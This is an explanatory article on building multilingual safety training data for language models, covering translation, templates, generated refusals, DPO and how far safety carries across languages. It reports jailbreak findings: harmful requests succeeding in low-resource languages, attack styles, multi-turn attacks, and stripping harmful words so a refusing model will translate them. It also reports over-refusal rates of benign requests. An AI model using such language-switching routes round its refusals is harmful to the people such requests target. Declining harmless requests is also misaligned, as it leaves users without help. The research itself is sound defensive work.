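# Building safety training data for language models in many languages, and how far its effects carry over

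## What safety training data is and why language matters

Safety training data is a set of example questions and answers from which a large language model learns to decline harmful requests. The model gets most of its abilities, including its use of many languages, from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It learns to refuse requests for help with fraud or weapons mainly in a later, much shorter stage of training, on unsafe questions that developers have paired with safe answers. Most of the openly available data for that stage is in English, but users write in many other languages, and a model that declines a request in English will sometimes fulfil the same request in Greek or Bengali.

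Developers who want to close this gap need data in more languages. They usually start with seed questions, which are unsafe questions from an existing set, most often in English. They translate or adapt these questions and have models write the answers. It is still unclear how much protection this provides in each language and what it makes worse elsewhere.

### Training records and two ways to use them

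The smallest useful record has two parts, an unsafe question and a safe answer. A safe answer gives no harmful help. It may only refuse, or it may also explain the refusal and suggest something legitimate. For example, a model asked how to forge a prescription declines and suggests seeing a doctor. Some records also include an answer that complies, as an example of what to avoid. The question and its two answers form a preference pair, in which the safe answer is usually called "chosen" and the unsafe one "rejected". *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) presents RefusEU, a dataset with over 4,000 of these pairs in each of 12 European languages. Its chosen answers are always refusals.

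Each training example in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs only a question and a safe answer, with no bad answer included. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each word of the safe answer more probable, given the question and the words before it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses both answers. Before it, the standard way to learn from preferences was to train a separate reward model that scored answers, and then to push the language model towards high scores with reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss, computed directly from the pairs, can replace both steps. A loss is the number that training tries to make small. For one preference pair it is

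$$
L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, r(y_w) - \beta\, r(y_l)\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}
$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the question, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "win" and "lose").
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after question $x$; $\theta$ stands for its weights.
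- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began. This is normally the model as SFT left it, so SFT usually comes first.
- $r(y)$ is the log-ratio of an answer: the logarithm of its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the reference model.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer picks. In the derivation it is the size of the penalty for drifting away from the reference model.
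- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

Each log-ratio measures how far training has changed an answer's probability from that under the reference model. Suppose the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × (−3) = 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is about 0.622, the loss is −log 0.622, or about 0.47. At the start of training, both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training had gone the wrong way, with −3 for the chosen answer and +2 for the rejected one, the loss would be about 0.97. The update would also be weighted more heavily, because it scales with σ of the bracket's negative, which is 0.62 in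 the bad case and 0.38 in the good one. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model could degenerate.

The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is σ of the difference between the answers' rewards. A model that maximises reward under the penalty $\beta$ for drift has a known mathematical form. Solving that form for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the question. That term would take a lot of computation to calculate, but it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, leaving only the log-ratios.

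The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so values of −1 and −6 also give 0.47, even though the safe answer has become less probable than it was before training. Because DPO trains the model to rank one answer above another, the choice of rejected answer in safety data affects what the model learns as much as the choice of refusal.

### How researchers measure safety

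Researchers usually measure safety by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer; lower is safer. Some tests state the request plainly, while others use an attack style, a way of rewording or framing the request, for instance as fiction, so that the model is less likely to decline it. Tests can produce tens of thousands of answers in dozens of languages, too many for people to read, so another model normally acts as the judge. The judge is often a guard model, trained only to label questions or answers as safe or unsafe. Krasnodębska and colleagues run two guard models on every answer and use a third, general-purpose model when the two disagree.

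A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero, so careful studies also report over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. The hardest test of over-refusal uses benign pairs, which are harmless questions worded like harmful ones.

Comparisons between languages also need some measure of how much text a model has seen in each. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge public scrape of the web. They call a language high-resource above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. Krasnodębska and colleagues, by contrast, count Polish and Czech as low-resource, along with Latvian. Swahili is low-resource by the Common Crawl rule, but Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety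 Training Datasets*, place it in the middle because developers can find more curated datasets for it than for a language like Hausa. Two studies that report results for "low-resource languages" may therefore cover quite different languages.

Cross-lingual transfer occurs when training in one language changes a model's behaviour in another. If transfer were complete, English safety data would be enough for speakers of every language.

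### The gap between languages

An early, much-cited study by Deng and colleagues found that transfer was incomplete. They gathered 315 harmful English questions, 15 from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report and 300 from a set that Anthropic had collected by having people attack its models. Native speakers translated them into nine languages: Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Other native speakers checked a sample. The test set is called MultiJail. The team put the questions to the mid-2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 without adding any attack prompts, translated the answers back into English, and used GPT-4 to judge them. In a pilot, GPT-4's labels had agreed closely with human raters' labels.

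In English, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.63% of the questions, or two out of 315. Its average across the nine other languages was 10.19%. GPT-4's rate was 0.95% in English and averaged 5.96% in the other languages. Unsafe answers were more common in languages that are scarcer on the web. ChatGPT's rate was 4.34% in the high-resource group, 11.32% in the medium-resource group and 14.92% in the low-resource group. In Bengali, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, the rate was 28.25%, far above the average for its group.

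Translation quality does not explain the difference between languages. When Deng and colleagues used machine translations instead, ChatGPT's average unsafe rate rose only from 10.19% to 11.15%. They attribute the difference to safety training that concentrates on English, after pretraining has taught the model many languages. An attacker can easily exploit this by trying one language after another, and at least one of the nine worked on ChatGPT for 44.76% of the questions. Language mattered less when a widely shared English jailbreak text was attached, because ChatGPT's unsafe rate was already 72.06% in English, compared with 80.92% in the other languages. Deng and colleagues also proposed a remedy called Self-Defence, in which the model writes its own multilingual training data.

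Those models are long out of date, and results from 2026 are more mixed. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download, on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. They compared the English originals with versions in 59 other languages from their dataset, MSafeTemp. MSafeTemp swaps words within each request as well as translating it, so this comparison mixes two changes. A middle column therefore gives the ASR on English requests that were reworded in the same way but not translated.

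| Model | English originals (ASR, %) | Reworded English (ASR, %) | Translations, average (ASR, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 13.7 |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5 | 5.3 | 13.0 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 |

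Olmo behaves much as ChatGPT did in 2023, and testing it only in English would have found no failures in 200 attempts. Qwen shows almost no gap between languages; its highest ASR is 1.2%, in Zulu. GPT-OSS also has a very low ASR in every language, but it declines 31.8% of the benign pairs, compared with 3.5% for Qwen. Llama shows the opposite pattern and is weakest in English. Part of that difference comes from wording, since rewording alone lowered its ASR from 13.0% to 8.0%. The rest, from 8.0% to 5.3%, remains when the wording is comparable. For Apertus-70B, correcting for wording widens the gap.

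The average over 59 languages also hides large differences between them. Llama's ASR is 0.5% in Spanish and 0.4% in Dutch, but 16.0% in Yoruba, 15.7% in Nepali and 14.5% in Japanese, all above its ASR for the English originals. The newer small Apertus model averages 1.9% but reaches 15.5% in Yoruba. The amount of text available in a language does not fully explain these differences. Olmo's ASR is higher in Greek (24.4%) than in Yoruba (16.8%) or Zulu (15.2%), and Llama's is high in Japanese even though Japanese is not a low-resource language.

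The effect of translation also depends on the choice of questions. Gemma's ASR fell with translation on HarmBench, but rose from 0.8% to 3.2% on a second set of 500 seed questions from WildGuardMix, a public collection of longer and more adversarial prompts. For Olmo and Llama, ASR changed in the same direction on both sets. All these figures depend on one judge model, though the main results went in the same direction when two judges from a different model family scored a sample of 5,000 answers.

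The leading commercial models seem to have closed most of the safety gap between languages on plain translated questions. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran MultiJail on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, results in low-resource and high-resource languages were within 1% of each other. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), as reported by Onuoha and colleagues, likewise found that single translated requests had largely stopped working on commercial models, but that attacks spread over several turns still drew harmful answers in low-resource languages roughly 42% to 71% of the time. Smaller open models lag behind. According to *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B are both still substantially less safe outside English on MultiJail.

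A lower ASR outside English is not always a sign of better safety training. In the main experiment of Lee and colleagues, models produced less harmful content when requests about national security and public safety were in Korean than when they were in English. When the researchers removed the attack styles and asked directly, this gap shrank for closed commercial models and reversed for open ones. They suggest that part of the effect came from the attack wording, which had been refined in English and worked less well in Korean. That cannot account for Llama's result on HarmBench, because the requests there are already direct.

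### The shortage of data outside English

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. English was the only language in 113 of them, or 78.5%. Ten were only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each. The remaining 16 combined English with other languages, and the broadest covered 106 languages through automatic translation from English. Across all languages, 112 of the 144 datasets were only for testing, and just six consisted of good exchanges written for a model to learn from.

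Datasets that go beyond English mostly cover other languages with plentiful digital resources. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 studies from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the languages into six classes by digital resources. It found that 89.7% of the datasets included a language from the richest class and 7.7% included one from the poorest. Chinese, French and Italian appeared most often. Research attention is skewed in the same way. Yong and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 300 publications and found that the language gap was still growing, as summarised in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

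Even these counts overstate coverage of the smaller languages, because a dataset that lists a language may hold very little in it. Onuoha and colleagues audited the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of 21 resources, taking each language separately. Some material that its makers described as native writing was machine-translated from English, and several supposedly separate datasets reused the same text under new labels. They found no native-language material on self-harm or sexual content in Hausa or Swahili. Volume is easier to supply than native writing. MSafeTemp's training portion contains more than a million prompts in 44 languages, all derived from 2,500 English questions.

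## Obtaining unsafe questions in many languages

Native speakers write the most convincing unsafe questions, but recruiting them for such material is slow and expensive. According to Neuwinger and colleagues, human-written attack sets rarely cover low-resource languages at scale. Developers therefore merge existing English sets, translate them, have a model write new questions from a list of harms, or turn old questions into templates and fill in new details. Most translated and template-based data starts from questions first collected in English.

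### Merging existing sets

In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) describe Egida, a typical merged dataset of 2,949 harmful questions and instructions from nine public sets. Models wrote about two thirds of them, and people wrote 457, including 307 from HarmBench. The other 549 came from two compilations that borrow from older sets, including some of the nine, so the same question could easily enter Egida twice.

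The team read every question to confirm that it would lead to an unsafe or otherwise undesirable answer, and gave each one or more of 27 topic labels. They removed duplicates with MinHash, which compares short numerical fingerprints of the texts. This method finds near-copies but usually misses requests for the same thing in quite different words.

The team then put each question into 20 attack styles. Eighteen come from published attack research, and in the other two a Qwen model rewrites each request individually. Counting the plain form, each of the 2,949 questions has 21 versions, which would make 61,929 in total. The published total is 61,830, which is 99 fewer, probably because the team deleted the Qwen model's refusals. The paper gives the number of styles as 18 in the abstract and 20 in the introduction, but 20 fits the rest of the paper, which lists 11 styles for training and 9 for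 testing.

The dataset contains no more than 2,949 underlying questions, although its total size is larger. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues note that unsafe data is usually scarce because the number of fundamentally different harmful requests is limited. Some of the 27 topics are too small to analyse separately, so the team recommends grouping them. It also warns that users of other ages, regions or cultures may need topics that the dataset lacks. When five authors rated models' answers, they found some questions whose intent they did not consider clearly harmful, such as one asking why guns should be banned entirely.

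Merging is cheap and introduces no translation errors. But Egida is an English collection, and for any other language it is only raw material.

### Translating the questions

In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) built XSafety, a carefully translated test set. A maker of training data could follow the same steps. XSafety has 2,800 questions in each of ten languages, with 200 questions on each of 14 safety issues. Thirteen of the issues come from a Chinese benchmark and one, physical safety, comes from an English benchmark. The team avoided the well-known English sets from OpenAI and Anthropic because models might already have been trained on them.

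Before translating, the team removed questions about China, such as one on newcomers and crime in the region of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Google Translate produced the first draft. Professional translators then proofread it twice and could reword any question that would not express the same harm in the target culture. They changed 15.5% of the items in the first round and 3.4% in the second. In a final spot check of a tenth of the data, more than 99% of the items passed. The proofreading cost $3,000, or about 12 cents for each of the 25,200 translated questions.

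Without the proofreaders, about one question in six would have kept wording that a professional saw reason to change. This may matter little for a test set, since Deng and colleagues found that ChatGPT's unsafe rate was barely higher with machine translation than with human translation. It matters more for training, because a model that learns from stilted questions may not recognise the same request in the words that real users choose. Removing the questions about China makes results comparable across languages, but it also discards local harms, and only the translators' rewording could put any back.

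Developers who use a language model as the translator face another problem. These models produce good translations, but their own safety training often leads them to decline harmful text. Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, ran into this at NVIDIA while preparing Hindi training data for a small model, Nemotron-4-Mini-Hindi-4B. They wanted Llama-3.1-405B to translate a general English training set, because it could leave computer code, web addresses and formulas untouched and could process a whole text at once. For the unsafe examples they used a hybrid method:

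1. A guard model labels every question and answer as safe or unsafe.
2. Llama translates the safe examples.
3. Google Cloud Translation, a conventional service that does not normally refuse, translates the unsafe ones.

Unsafe examples made up about 5% of the data. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set had about 200,000 English examples, so if about 5% of those were also unsafe, Google translated about 10,000 unsafe examples.

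By the developer's own account, its Hindi safety questions were translated from English along with the rest of a general mix, of which they were a small part. Sending the unsafe examples to Google's translator avoids Llama's refusals, but Google did worse in the company's own comparison. A judge model kept only translations with full marks on five criteria. About 100,000 of Llama's 200,000 SFT translations passed, compared with 90,000 of Google's, and in the preference data the figures were 100,000 and 80,000. The judge was itself a Llama derivative, which may have favoured Llama's style. If the guard model misses an unsafe question, Llama receives it and may return a refusal instead of a translation.

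Paul and colleagues tested the finished models on conversation, mathematics and following instructions, but not on safety. Their results therefore do not show how well the translated questions taught a model to decline harmful requests in Hindi.

### Writing new questions in each language

A developer can also have a model write new questions in the target language. For RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues combined 14 harm categories, such as fraud, hate and election interference, with 10 styles, such as youth slang, misspellings, regional dialect and a claim to scientific authority. The model receives a category, a specific activity within it, a style and a language, and writes one question. This method still involves translation, because the team wrote the instructions and examples in Polish and translated them into the other languages with DeepL, a machine translation service.

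The choice of generator matters a great deal. In a pilot with 500 questions per language, the team compared two models. The figures for four of the languages are the shares of generated questions that counted as unsafe:

| Language | Mistral-Small-24B (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.6 | 73.8 |
| Polish | 97.0 | 38.8 |
| Slovenian | 71.0 | 20.6 |
| Czech | 61.6 | 33.8 |

Nearly every question was in the requested language, so the models differed in how often they wrote harmful ones. Llama wrote them much more often in English than in the three Slavic languages. The same instructions can therefore produce many unsafe questions in one language and few in another.

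The full run produced over 100,000 candidates per language, an average of more than 700 for each of the 140 combinations of category and style. After filtering and the addition of answers, just over 4,000 were left in each language, or about 4%, and they were no longer spread evenly across categories. In the training portion, five categories, including violent crime and indiscriminate weapons, each have 350 questions per language, while defamation has 60, hate 48, and suicide and self-harm 35.

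The questions also did not always show the requested style, since the generator could ignore a style that did not suit the topic. In a manual review of 100 questions per language, the requested style was recognisable in 61 Polish questions and 88 Latvian ones, and the average across the 12 languages was 76. Counting the styles in the instructions will therefore overestimate the variety in the data.

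Direct generation can supply local detail that a translated question would lack. For example, one Slovak question about misusing someone else's technology cites a national law by number. But a model can also make up such details, and neither a guard model nor a language detector would flag the error.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, reduce that risk by starting from legal texts, specifically 17 sets of AI rules from 13 jurisdictions. They argue that translation loses expressions and culturally specific meanings that determine whether a request is harmful, and that a general list of harms overlooks what a particular jurisdiction prohibits. GPT-5 extracts the safety rules from each article in its original language, and the rules are then grouped into categories without being translated. For each rule, a model writes a question that violates it and a closely matched one that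 does not. It then rewrites the unsafe question as a plausible professional or official enquiry that mentions local institutions, and writes a harmless counterpart to that version. The finished set has 51,000 items, including answers, in 13 language settings, with Canadian French separate from French.

To test whether the rules depend on chance, the team repeated the extraction five times for five languages, and 98.6% of the rules kept their meaning. The team also showed 80 finished items in each language to speakers of that language, with ten people rating each item. Their judgements matched the official label 81.6% of the time on average.

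BabelSafe's questions are used to train and test guard models, but it is untested whether they would also teach a model to refuse. The method also favours places that have already written AI rules. The languages include Dutch, Turkish and Korean, but none from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia. Each jurisdiction has its own list of harms, so a difference in scores between two languages may come from the rules rather than the model.

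### Refilling templates

The template method of Neuwinger and colleagues avoids refusals by removing the harmful words from a request before translation. Only a few words make the request harmful, and a model that would refuse to translate the full request will usually translate it without those words.

Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, writes and translates the templates, and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, checks them. Gemma first replaces the harmful phrases in each seed question, ideally one to three words each, with slots named after the kind of thing that belongs there. GPT-OSS confirms that the template makes sense by itself and preserves the original harm. Gemma then translates only the text around the slots, leaving the slot names in English. If GPT-OSS finds a mistake, Gemma corrects only the faulty passage. Gemma also writes two paraphrases, so every seed question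 has three templates in each language.

Each template then receives up to five harmful fills, giving up to 15 harmful questions per seed and language. Inserting words directly into the slots would produce bad grammar in many languages. In Polish, for example, a noun's ending depends on its role in the sentence, and in Zulu other words must agree with the noun's class. Gemma therefore writes each question in full around the words it has chosen. Refusals could return here, because the model is now writing a complete harmful request. Gemma mostly complied, but a more cautious model might not.

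The same templates also produce benign pairs. The dataset separates those that are safe to answer in full from those that have a legitimate purpose but whose complete answers would reveal harmful detail. For localized prompts, Gemma uses a "cultural card", an automatically generated list of groups, organisations, events and institutions for each language.

One of the milder examples begins with a HarmBench request for a message encouraging students to bully a classmate. The example is from MSafeTemp's test set, but training questions go through the same stages. The benign fill in the table is hypothetical. The last column gives the yields for the portion of MSafeTemp built from WildGuardMix, which contains all the training data.

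| Stage | Bullying example, in German | Yield in the WildGuardMix portion |
|---|---|---|
| Seed question | A message urging students to join in bullying a classmate | 2,500 English questions |
| Template | A message urging `target_group` to join in the `harmful_activity` of a `victim_role` | One main template per usable seed |
| Translation | The same sentence in German, with the slots unchanged | 109,425 valid templates out of 110,000 |
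| Harmful fills | Local football fans, coordinated harassment, the opposing referee | About 1.54 million questions, 94% of the possible number |
| Benign fills | Local football fans, the farewell party, a retiring referee | 207,167 questions; 52% of candidates passed |
| Localized fills | A far-right movement and a pejorative term for naturalised Germans | 97,120 questions; 28% of templates were suitable |

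Harmless questions were much harder to produce than harmful ones. About three quarters of the rejected candidates for harmless questions were still unsafe, which suggests that a sentence written for a harmful purpose often keeps some of that purpose after its most harmful words are removed.

The paper gives several sizes for the dataset, which are consistent with each other. The WildGuardMix portion has 1,841,915 prompts in 44 languages, which is the "1.8M" in the main text. About 1.63 million of these are harmful, and the rest are benign. The training set has 1,473,095 prompts from 2,000 seeds, and the test set has 368,820 from the other 500. The figure in the list of contributions is only "more than 1 million". The abstract's count of 60 languages also covers the HarmBench portion, which adds 216,486 prompts used only for testing.

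That is an average of about 650 harmful questions from each seed. The fills vary widely, with around 70% of the harmful ones distinct within their language, but the seeds limit the kinds of harm. Erotic content and sex-related crimes make up almost a third of the WildGuardMix portion, and multiplying the seeds carries that emphasis into all 44 languages. Gemma, the generator, also reuses names. Elena appears as a character in 30 languages, and five first names account for 35% of all the names it generated in Swahili.

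Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag also co-wrote the technical report on Apertus 1.5, one of the model families they tested, so their paper is a second account from model developers. It describes a large dataset made specifically for safety, whereas NVIDIA used a translated general dataset with a small unsafe share.

### Cost, fluency, coverage and fidelity

Having people read the questions is the expensive part of every route. At XSafety's rate of 12 cents each, proofreading all the translated harmful questions in MSafeTemp would cost about $190,000. The actual cost would probably be higher, because many of the prompts are a paragraph long. Proofreading only the roughly 107,000 translated main templates would cost about $13,000 at the same rate, but Gemma could still make mistakes when it writes the filled questions.

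There is little evidence of fluency for text that no translator has read. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers rated MSafeTemp's prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness, but each of the 11 languages studied had only one or two raters. The reviewer of RefusEU worked from machine translations into English, which were enough to judge whether a question was dangerous, but not whether a Latvian speaker would phrase it that way. These studies do not establish that questions written directly in a language sound more natural than translated ones, though that would be expected.

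Translation stays closest to the original harm, especially when a professional compares the two versions. Templates can change the harm more. One WildGuardMix seed asks for a system to monitor people who bully others online. In a Ukrainian version, the same sentence is about political dissidents and their encrypted messages. This is a much more serious request, but every variant inherits the harm label of its English seed. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that localized fills can make a request more severe than its label suggests, and the Ukrainian example shows that ordinary fills can too. Directly generated questions have no original, so they can only be checked against their intended category. In RefusEU, at least 99 of the 100 questions reviewed in each language were on topic.

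Templates cover the most languages, 44 for training compared with 12 in RefusEU and 10 in XSafety. But they can only add new details to harms already written down in English, and they exclude questions whose harm does not fit into a few short phrases. Direct generation can start from harms that no English set contains, if someone lists them and the model generates questions about them.

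## Generating the safe answers and the answers to reject

Most public collections of unsafe questions exist for testing, so they rarely include answers that a developer could train on. Existing answers often no longer fit, because refilling a template with new words changes the question. A preference pair also needs a bad answer, preferably one that the model in training might give.

Translating English answers introduces errors. In NVIDIA's Hindi project, the judge model gave full marks to only about half of the examples Llama translated. Even an accurate translation can contain local facts that don't help the reader. An English reply to someone at risk of self-harm, for example, may name an American helpline, which is no use to someone in Slovakia. Translated refusals may also sound stiff, although there is little direct evidence of this. Recent multilingual datasets therefore usually contain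 answers that a model wrote directly in each language.

### Self-Defence, an early recipe

In Self-Defence, which Deng and colleagues proposed in 2023, a model writes its own training data and also translates it. The recipe has four steps:

1. The developer collects a few English examples. Some are unsafe questions with safe answers, and the others are ordinary questions with helpful answers.
2. The model writes more English examples of both kinds. Each unsafe question comes with an explanation of why it is inappropriate, and the explanations must not all begin in the same way.
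3. The model translates the questions and answers into each target language.
4. The developer merges all the languages and fine-tunes the same model on the result.

The ordinary questions are meant to keep the model from overfitting to the safety examples. As printed, the algorithm translates the whole set into one language, adds the translations to the set, and then repeats this for the next language. With nine languages, this would double the original 50 pairs nine times, to 25,600. The actual training set had 500 pairs, so the team evidently translated only the English ones.

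Those 500 pairs were 50 English pairs and their translations into the nine other languages of MultiJail. Three in ten were unsafe examples, about 150 in total or 15 per language, and the rest were general. The team trained ChatGPT on the set for three passes. On plain requests, the average share of unsafe answers in the nine languages fell by about three fifths, from 10.19% to 3.95%. With an English attack instruction attached, it fell by only about a quarter, from 80.92% to 60.00%.

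Deng and colleagues also varied the unsafe share of the training pairs. They tested the results on only 30 MultiJail questions per language. They measured usefulness by averaging accuracy on two multilingual tests, one of common-sense questions and one of whether one sentence follows from another.

| Unsafe share of training pairs | Safe answers to plain requests (%) | Safe answers under attack (%) | Accuracy on general tests (%) |
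|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82.33 | 37.00 | 46.67 |
| 30% | 93.00 | 34.00 | 41.39 |
| 70% | 95.33 | 69.00 | 40.83 |
| 100% | 97.67 | 83.67 | 35.28 |

At 30%, the share used in the main experiment, this sample shows no gain in safety under attack. The 0% row seems to describe a model trained only on general pairs. If so, ordinary fine-tuning had already made the model safer under attack, since the original ChatGPT gave safe answers only 17.60% of the time on the full test. Some of the improvement from 80.92% to 60.00% may then have little to do with the safety examples, but the sample is too small to be sure.

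Usefulness fell as the share of unsafe pairs in training rose. Deng and colleagues suggest that this was because the safe answers were too thin, since most only declined and briefly explained why. They proposed fuller explanations that would try to dissuade the user, but did not test them. Another possible cause is that the model forgot how to answer in the expected form. When it was trained only on unsafe pairs, its accuracy on the sentence test was 23.33%, worse than guessing among the three possible labels.

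### Where later datasets get their answers

Egida's answers are all in English, but its method would work in any language. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues took the safe answers from two small models, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Small, which they did not train or test in their main experiments. They gave both models the questions in plain form and told them to reply as harmlessly as possible and not to address the request directly. A guard model, Llama Guard 3, then labelled the replies, and the team reviewed the ones it selected.

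Mistral was the riskier source of answers, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 21% on Egida's plain questions, compared with 1% for Phi-3. The team still preferred Mistral's answers when they were safe, because they were elaborate and well written, whereas Phi-3 mostly returned one-line refusals. It used Phi-3's answers where Mistral had no safe answer. The team then paired each safe answer with the plain question and with every version of that question in a different attack style. The answers therefore address only what the user is really asking for, not the fiction or exercise around it.

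The rejected answers in Egida come from the target model, the model the developer wants to make safer. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues put the training questions to four targets, two Llama models and two Qwen models, and kept the unsafe replies. This produced between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per target, with fewer pairs for targets that gave unsafe replies less often.

For RefusEU, Krasnodębska and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B to write refusals directly in each of the 12 languages. They instructed it to decline firmly but respectfully, explain what is unsafe about the question and describe the possible consequences. The rejected answers come from a model that in effect had no refusal training. They discarded answers in the wrong language and kept a pair only if two guard models both labelled the refusal safe and at least one labelled the rejected answer unsafe. The pairs are fixed, so every developer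 who uses RefusEU trains on the same answers.

MSafeTemp has separate answers for its two training stages. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Gemma-4-31B writes refusals in three lengths, along with helpful answers to harmless questions, and GPT-OSS-120B checks them. For borderline questions, Gemma writes a helpful partial answer that leaves out the harmful detail. Neuwinger and colleagues add general instruction data after removing every reply that opens with a refusal.

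The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses answers from the model after SFT. This model answers each harmful question three times and each harmless one twice, and it also writes one refusal on instruction. GPT-OSS-120B labels all the answers. A harmful question yields a pair if the model's uninstructed answers include both a refusal and a compliant answer. A harmless question yields a pair of a helpful answer and a needless refusal, with the instructed refusal used if the uninstructed answers contain none.

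| Dataset | Safe answers | Answers to reject | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Defence | The target model, translated from English | None | 70% of pairs |
| Egida | Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Small | The target model | None |
| RefusEU | Llama-3.1-70B, in each language | A model without refusal training in effect | None |
| MSafeTemp, SFT | Gemma-4-31B | None | Benign questions and general instructions |
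| MSafeTemp, DPO | The tuned target model | The tuned target model | 91% of pairs for Apertus |

### One question in two languages

One Slovenian question in RefusEU asks how to fill out a false insurance claim. This example uses a similar question, with invented wording, to show how a developer builds a record. The developer starts with an English seed question and obtains a German version. The developer then instructs a model to write a safe answer in each language that declines, gives the reason and suggests something legitimate. To get an answer to reject, the developer puts each version of the question to the target model several times and keeps a reply that complies. The table shows only the opening words of those replies.

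| Field | English record | German record |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How do I claim on my insurance for damage that never happened? | Wie mache ich bei meiner Versicherung einen Schaden geltend, den es nie gab? |
| Chosen answer | I can't help with that. Claiming for damage that never happened is fraud, and you could face prosecution. If your insurer has turned down a genuine claim, I can help you write a complaint. You can also contact your state's insurance department. | Dabei kann ich nicht helfen. Wer einen erfundenen Schaden meldet, macht sich strafbar. Wenn Ihre Versicherung einen echten Schaden nicht bezahlt, helfe ich Ihnen gern bei einer Beschwerde. Sie können sich auch an den Versicherungsombudsmann wenden. |
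| Rejected answer | There are several ways to do this. First, … | Dafür gibt es mehrere Möglichkeiten. Zuerst … |

The two chosen answers make the same points but end differently. The last sentence of the English answer refers an American user to a state office, while that of the German answer names the Versicherungsombudsmann, a body that handles consumers' complaints against insurers in Germany. A direct translation would have sent the German user to an office that does not exist in Germany.

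If the target model already declines the English question every time, it produces no English answer to reject, so only the German pair exists. Sampling from the target therefore automatically yields more pairs where the model is still inconsistent.

A benign pair could come from the same template. The user might ask how to claim for damage that happened during a holiday. The chosen answer would explain which photos and receipts the insurer needs, and the rejected answer would be a refusal based on mistaking the question for fraud.

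### Short refusals and fuller answers

Short refusals are easy to write and check, even in a language the developer does not read, but they give users little help and the model little to learn from. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues point out that refusals are nearly identical to one another, and that this lack of variety may limit the trained model's robustness.

The mathematics of DPO adds a reason to care about the opening words. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Its log-ratio is therefore the sum of the log-ratios of the words:

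$$
r(y) = \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}
$$

Here $y_t$ is the word at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is all the words before it. (Models work with tokens, which are often parts of words, but the sum is the same.) In the insurance example, suppose that training raises the probability of the opening "I can't help with that" from 10% to 80% and lowers that of "There are several ways to do this" from 60% to 3%. The log-ratios of the two openings are then about +2.1 and −3.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47, even if the probability of every later word stays the same. Much of the reduction in loss can therefore come from changing how an answer begins, even if the chosen answer includes a long explanation.

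SFT treats the explanation differently, because every word of the answer contributes to the loss. An answer that explains the danger and offers an alternative trains the model to produce those parts too. It also trains the model on more text in the target language. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that one model they tested, GPT-OSS-20B, almost always refused with the same English sentence, whatever the language of the question. Such a refusal is safe, but many users would not understand it.

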